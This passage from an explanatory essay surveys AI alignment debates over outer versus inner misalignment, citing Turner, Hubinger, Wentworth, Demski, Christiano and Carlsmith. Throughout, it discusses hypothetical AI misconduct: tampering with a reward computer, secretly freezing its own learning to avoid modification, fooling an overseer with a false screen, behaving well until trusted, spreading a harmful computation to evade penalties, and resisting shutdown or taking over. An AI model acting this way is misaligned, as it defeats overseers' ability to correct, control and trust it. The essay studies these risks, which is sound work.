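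He doesn't dispute Harth's claim. He is 95 per cent confident that any such score will have flaws a superintelligence could exploit, and he says nobody knows an outer-aligned objective for any real-world task, even copying a strawberry and then stopping. He also argues that penalties can't make a physical scoring device safe. Suppose a system runs for a million steps, earning 1 point for each step of honest work and losing 1,000 points for each step it spends tampering with the scoring computer. It could tamper for ten steps, lose 10,000 points, take control of the computer, and then award itself 100 points for every remaining step. It would finish with about 100 million points, compared with 1 million for an honest system.

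Turner does not see these failures as evidence that alignment is hard, because developers don't need such a score and so wouldn't have to solve Harth's problem. They would instead need to know which rewards lead to which values, especially early in training. To avoid being changed, a superintelligent system could secretly set its own learning rate to zero, and its scores would then have no effect. If a system formed good values while people could still check its work, they wouldn't have to judge its later work accurately to train it.

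### Whether training finds the flaws anyway

Training can select for behaviour that exploits a flawed reward even if the model doesn't have reward as a goal. Suppose a model cheats by chance on one attempt in a thousand, and cheating scores better than honest work. If each round of training multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.5, the model cheats about half the time after 17 rounds and more than 99 per cent of the time after 30. In the best-of-n experiments of Gao and colleagues, quality fell although nobody updated the language model, so a goal of getting reward can't explain the result.

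But training can reinforce only actions that a model tries. If a model has no chance of cheating, multiplying the odds leaves them at zero. Turner gives the example of someone who likes sweets but has sworn never to visit a dentist, and so never experiences any rewards a visit might bring. A model that already cared about people might likewise avoid trying harmful actions. Whether training teaches a model to cheat then depends largely on whether it develops good values before it discovers how to cheat.

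Good values may also fail once a person or a model finds a direct source of reward. Turner describes a woman who had an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain. It also gave her sexual pleasure, and over two years she neglected her family and her hygiene to spend whole days pressing its button. He uses the case to show that the brain's reward circuits would be a terrible objective to maximise. The case also shows that such a source can override values even when they arose in the way he prefers.

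Turner's essay includes an imagined conversation with Hubinger, who called it a reasonable representation of his views. They discuss someone who watches an agent through one-way glass and rewards it for reaching a gold coin at the end of a maze. The agent could fool her by covering the glass with a screen that shows a false picture. The imagined Hubinger agrees that this flaw wouldn't matter if training produced an agent that wanted gold coins. But the same rewards could produce an agent that wanted any metal disc. Designers would need more training data to rule out silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception, so in practice they should worry about flaws in the reward.

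One reader accepted the chisel comparison but drew the opposite conclusion, that alignment is harder than Harth's claim suggests. If rewards shape a model only indirectly, developers have even less control over the values it learns. Turner calls the link between rewards and values the bottleneck, and he doesn't offer a solution in the essay. He shows that an aligned objective may be unnecessary in principle, but nobody yet knows how to align a model reliably without one.

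Christiano proposed a less demanding standard in comments on a draft of the essay. As Turner reports it, the reward need only agree with what people want in situations the system can reach, closely enough that the system can't predict the differences. The judge with false beliefs met this standard as long as the model couldn't tell which questions she would get wrong. A commenter on *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* likewise argues that an objective need only withstand the abilities of the system being trained, because developers don't need protection from every imaginable optimiser. This lower standard makes Harth's problem easier, but it still rises as the system becomes more capable.

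### One failure under two labels

*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* gives an example of a failure that is hard to classify. A system earns points in training for answering questions correctly, and the scoring is always accurate. Once deployed, it kidnaps people and forces them to ask it easy questions. A penalty for kidnapping would have prevented this, so the objective seems to be at fault. But the designers wanted correct answers and rewarded them, so the system also seems to have learned the wrong lesson from a good objective.

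Compare this with the maze agent that learned to head for red objects instead of doors. Three published ways of drawing the line give three different sets of labels:

| Who draws the line | What outer alignment requires | Kidnapping | Red objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | The best-scoring behaviour is acceptable, given unlimited data | Outer | Inner |
| John Wentworth | Every model that does well in training also does well in use | Outer | Outer |
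| A commenter replying to Wentworth | The objective rewards good behaviour in the training situations | Inner | Inner |

Even specialists classify such cases inconsistently. More than ten full-time alignment researchers considered a system that learned to write useful code and later forced people to approve useless code. Most called this outer misalignment. When they then heard that the system had planned this all along and had written useful code only to win people's trust, almost all of them called it inner misalignment. But the second story only adds a detail to the first, so anyone who called the second inner misalignment should at least have called the first ambiguous.

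Wentworth, an alignment researcher, defended his way of separating outer from inner misalignment in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). He argued that if a model behaves badly in use despite having the best possible training score, the score favoured a bad model, which is an outer failure. Inner misalignment can be the cause only if training failed to find the model with the best score.

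Wentworth applies this to evolution. Before birth control existed, wanting it didn't reduce how many children people had, so selection in that environment allowed a desire that reduces reproduction today. He calls this an outer failure. Masturbation was already possible then and presumably wasted some effort, so he calls it an inner failure that better optimisation would have removed.

Richard Ngo objected that training never matches the real world exactly, so almost every failure would count as outer. Wentworth replied that the two don't have to match if the training method can cope with the differences. Hubinger said that his own definition covers only the objective and assumes that the model has seen every situation. Wentworth eventually decided that they were using the same words for different things, and restated his argument in their terms:

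outer alignment + no generalisation error + full optimisation ⇒ alignment.

Generalisation error here means failing in new situations after doing well in training. Under Wentworth's original definition, a solution to outer alignment also solves generalisation error, so only imperfect optimisation remains. Hubinger's definition is narrower and leaves both generalisation error and imperfect optimisation to be solved.

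The argument continued in 2021 in the comments on Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. Wentworth claimed there that an objective has no definite meaning without its data. If a programmer reverses "true" and "false" in the formula that scores an image classifier, the classifier learns the wrong answers. Reversing the labels in the dataset has exactly the same effect. He concluded that there is no line between a bad objective and bad training data.

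Demski was not persuaded. He thought a problem could be both outer and inner, and he wanted to keep the objective separate from how a learning method fills gaps in its information. Wentworth answered that if a problem is both, people still have to solve the outer part, because they need to work out what they want. Developers have to get the same things right under either definition, but how much of that falls under Harth's claim depends on which definition is used.

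Christiano avoids the dispute by using the terms "outer" and "inner" more narrowly. In an interview that Turner quotes, he says that one can't generally divide a system into an outer part and an inner part. He mostly uses the terms for a two-step strategy in which developers find an objective that captures what people want and then build a system that adopts it. Hubinger has written that the biggest mistake in the terminology was to assume that this strategy is the right way to build an aligned model.

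Debate and amplification largely follow this strategy, so Harth's use of the terms is reasonable. A solution to his problem would complete the first step, but it might not help developers who followed another strategy. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes one way to avoid the split. It defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy used in training, and tries to reduce the whole problem to generalisation.

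### Good objectives and bad goals

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of failure. In its example of bad generalisation, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place instead of the coin. A more careful judge would not have helped, because every reward in training was correct. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to seek the keys as well as the open chests.

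Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett make a similar point about much more capable systems in *Misalignment and Catastrophe*. They count bad incentives as only one source of misaligned goals, so on their account solving Harth's problem would remove only one of the dangers.

Demski sees the core of the inner problem as the lack of a guarantee that training won't select a model with harmful goals of its own. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* argues that a large enough set of possible models includes some that pursue such goals. Some of these would score very well in training, perhaps because they behave well until people start to rely on them. Training selects for high scores, so it could select one of them.

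Developers might not be able to exclude such models by favouring simple ones. A model with a hidden goal should take longer to describe, because it has to represent the goal and plan for it as well as do its job. But a model that predicts human text already has to represent people who plan and deceive. It could reuse that knowledge for its own plans, so the extra description might be very short.

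Developers could also penalise slow models. One such measure is

length of description + log₂(running time),

so a model that takes twice as long pays the same penalty as one with an extra bit in its description. But a harmful calculation doesn't have to happen all at once. Suppose an air traffic control system needs a billion extra steps to crack a password. If it does a million of them each day, it finishes in less than three years, without a noticeable delay on any day.

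Another idea is to train 100 models and act only when they agree. If at least one is accurate and harmless, a harmful model can only agree with the others or prevent a decision. Demski thinks other drawbacks make the method unattractive. The method also requires someone to give the right answer when the models disagree. For work that people can't evaluate, this again requires finding a reliable judge. Progress on Harth's problem could therefore help with the inner problem too.

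The missing guarantee means that developers can't rule out harmful goals just by pointing to a good objective, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce such goals. A comment under *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* adds that developers may not have to solve inner alignment directly, since AI control methods aim to prevent a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe.

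### Strange motives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that training doesn't give a system the goals its developers aim for. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, summarised the book's main argument in a talk in December 2025. According to that argument, methods like today's will give AI systems a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high scores in training. The world such a system would most want is worthless by human standards, the argument continues, and a superintelligent system could take over and create it.

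If they are right, a perfect objective would not be enough, because a system could score perfectly on it for reasons that have nothing to do with what people want. Harth's problem would then be secondary, and people would need a way to control which goals training produces.

A critic on LessWrong disputed a related argument in 2025, although the critic also considered superintelligence terrifying and had given copies of the book to two mathematicians. The argument was that many different AI systems could pass the same tests, so developers can't know which of them they will get. The critic replied that neural networks favour simple rules. Suppose the training data contain three examples, in which 1 gives 2, 2 gives 4 and 3 gives 6. Doubling the number fits all three, and so does

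2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3),

which gives 14 for the number 4 instead of 8. A method that favours simple rules will choose doubling, so the existence of other rules that fit is not enough to make the result unpredictable.

The critic thought the real difficulty was that nobody knows which training data would imply the behaviour people want. Developers who wanted 14 would have to include the number 4 in their data. The critic considered current language models fairly safe because developers make only limited changes to systems that imitate text from the internet. The danger would grow when AI systems trained other systems on data that people couldn't check fast enough. Successful training could then produce the wrong behaviour because the reward was faulty.

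A defender of the original argument accepted that networks favour simple rules but thought this was not enough to remove the problem. The simplest rule that fits the data may still be one that nobody wants, and the defender thought developers should have to show that their data exclude such rules. The critic agreed that a more careful version of the argument might succeed.

This criticism makes Harth's problem more important than it is in the book. To add the right cases, developers need to know the right answers, and for work beyond human ability they need a judge who can supply them. A solution to Harth's problem would provide those answers but would not tell developers which cases to include, because Hubinger's test assumes unlimited data.

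Carlsmith considers it plausible that AI systems will have strange motives, but he has doubts. Evolution acted on creatures that had no concept of genetic fitness, whereas language models learn human concepts such as goodness before developers train them to be assistants. It has also been fairly easy to make models into reasonable assistants. He complains that some people treat each strange failure as evidence about alignment but learn nothing from the successes.

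Carlsmith mainly objects to the step from strange motives to catastrophe. He thinks the book updates an older argument that a superintelligence needs exactly the right values. For example, a system with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the universe with one pleasant experience, repeated forever. That is a reason not to make any system an all-powerful ruler. In the older argument, even a system with perfect values would take over and wouldn't let people switch it off. Carlsmith wants developers to build systems that follow instructions safely and help people handle later decisions. Such a system might refuse an immoral order but still let people retrain it or shut it down.

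He knows of no argument that a small flaw in a system's motives would make it resist correction. An image classifier can mistake a slightly altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus, which no person would do, but this only shows that it sometimes behaves strangely. To predict a catastrophe, the book would have to show that an AI system will behave strangely in the situations that matter most, and will do so by seizing power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* makes a similar point with the example of a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The system's goal is misaligned, but that alone gives little reason to expect a disaster.

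Carlsmith accepts that a system pursuing a long-term result persistently and creatively may have reasons to take power, and that developers have to prevent this. His argument about generalisation also assumes that they can get good behaviour on training inputs. He says this is not trivial once a system is too sophisticated for them to evaluate its behaviour well. They would then need a better judge, so a solution to Harth's problem would be useful on Carlsmith's view even if it did not provide a perfect objective.
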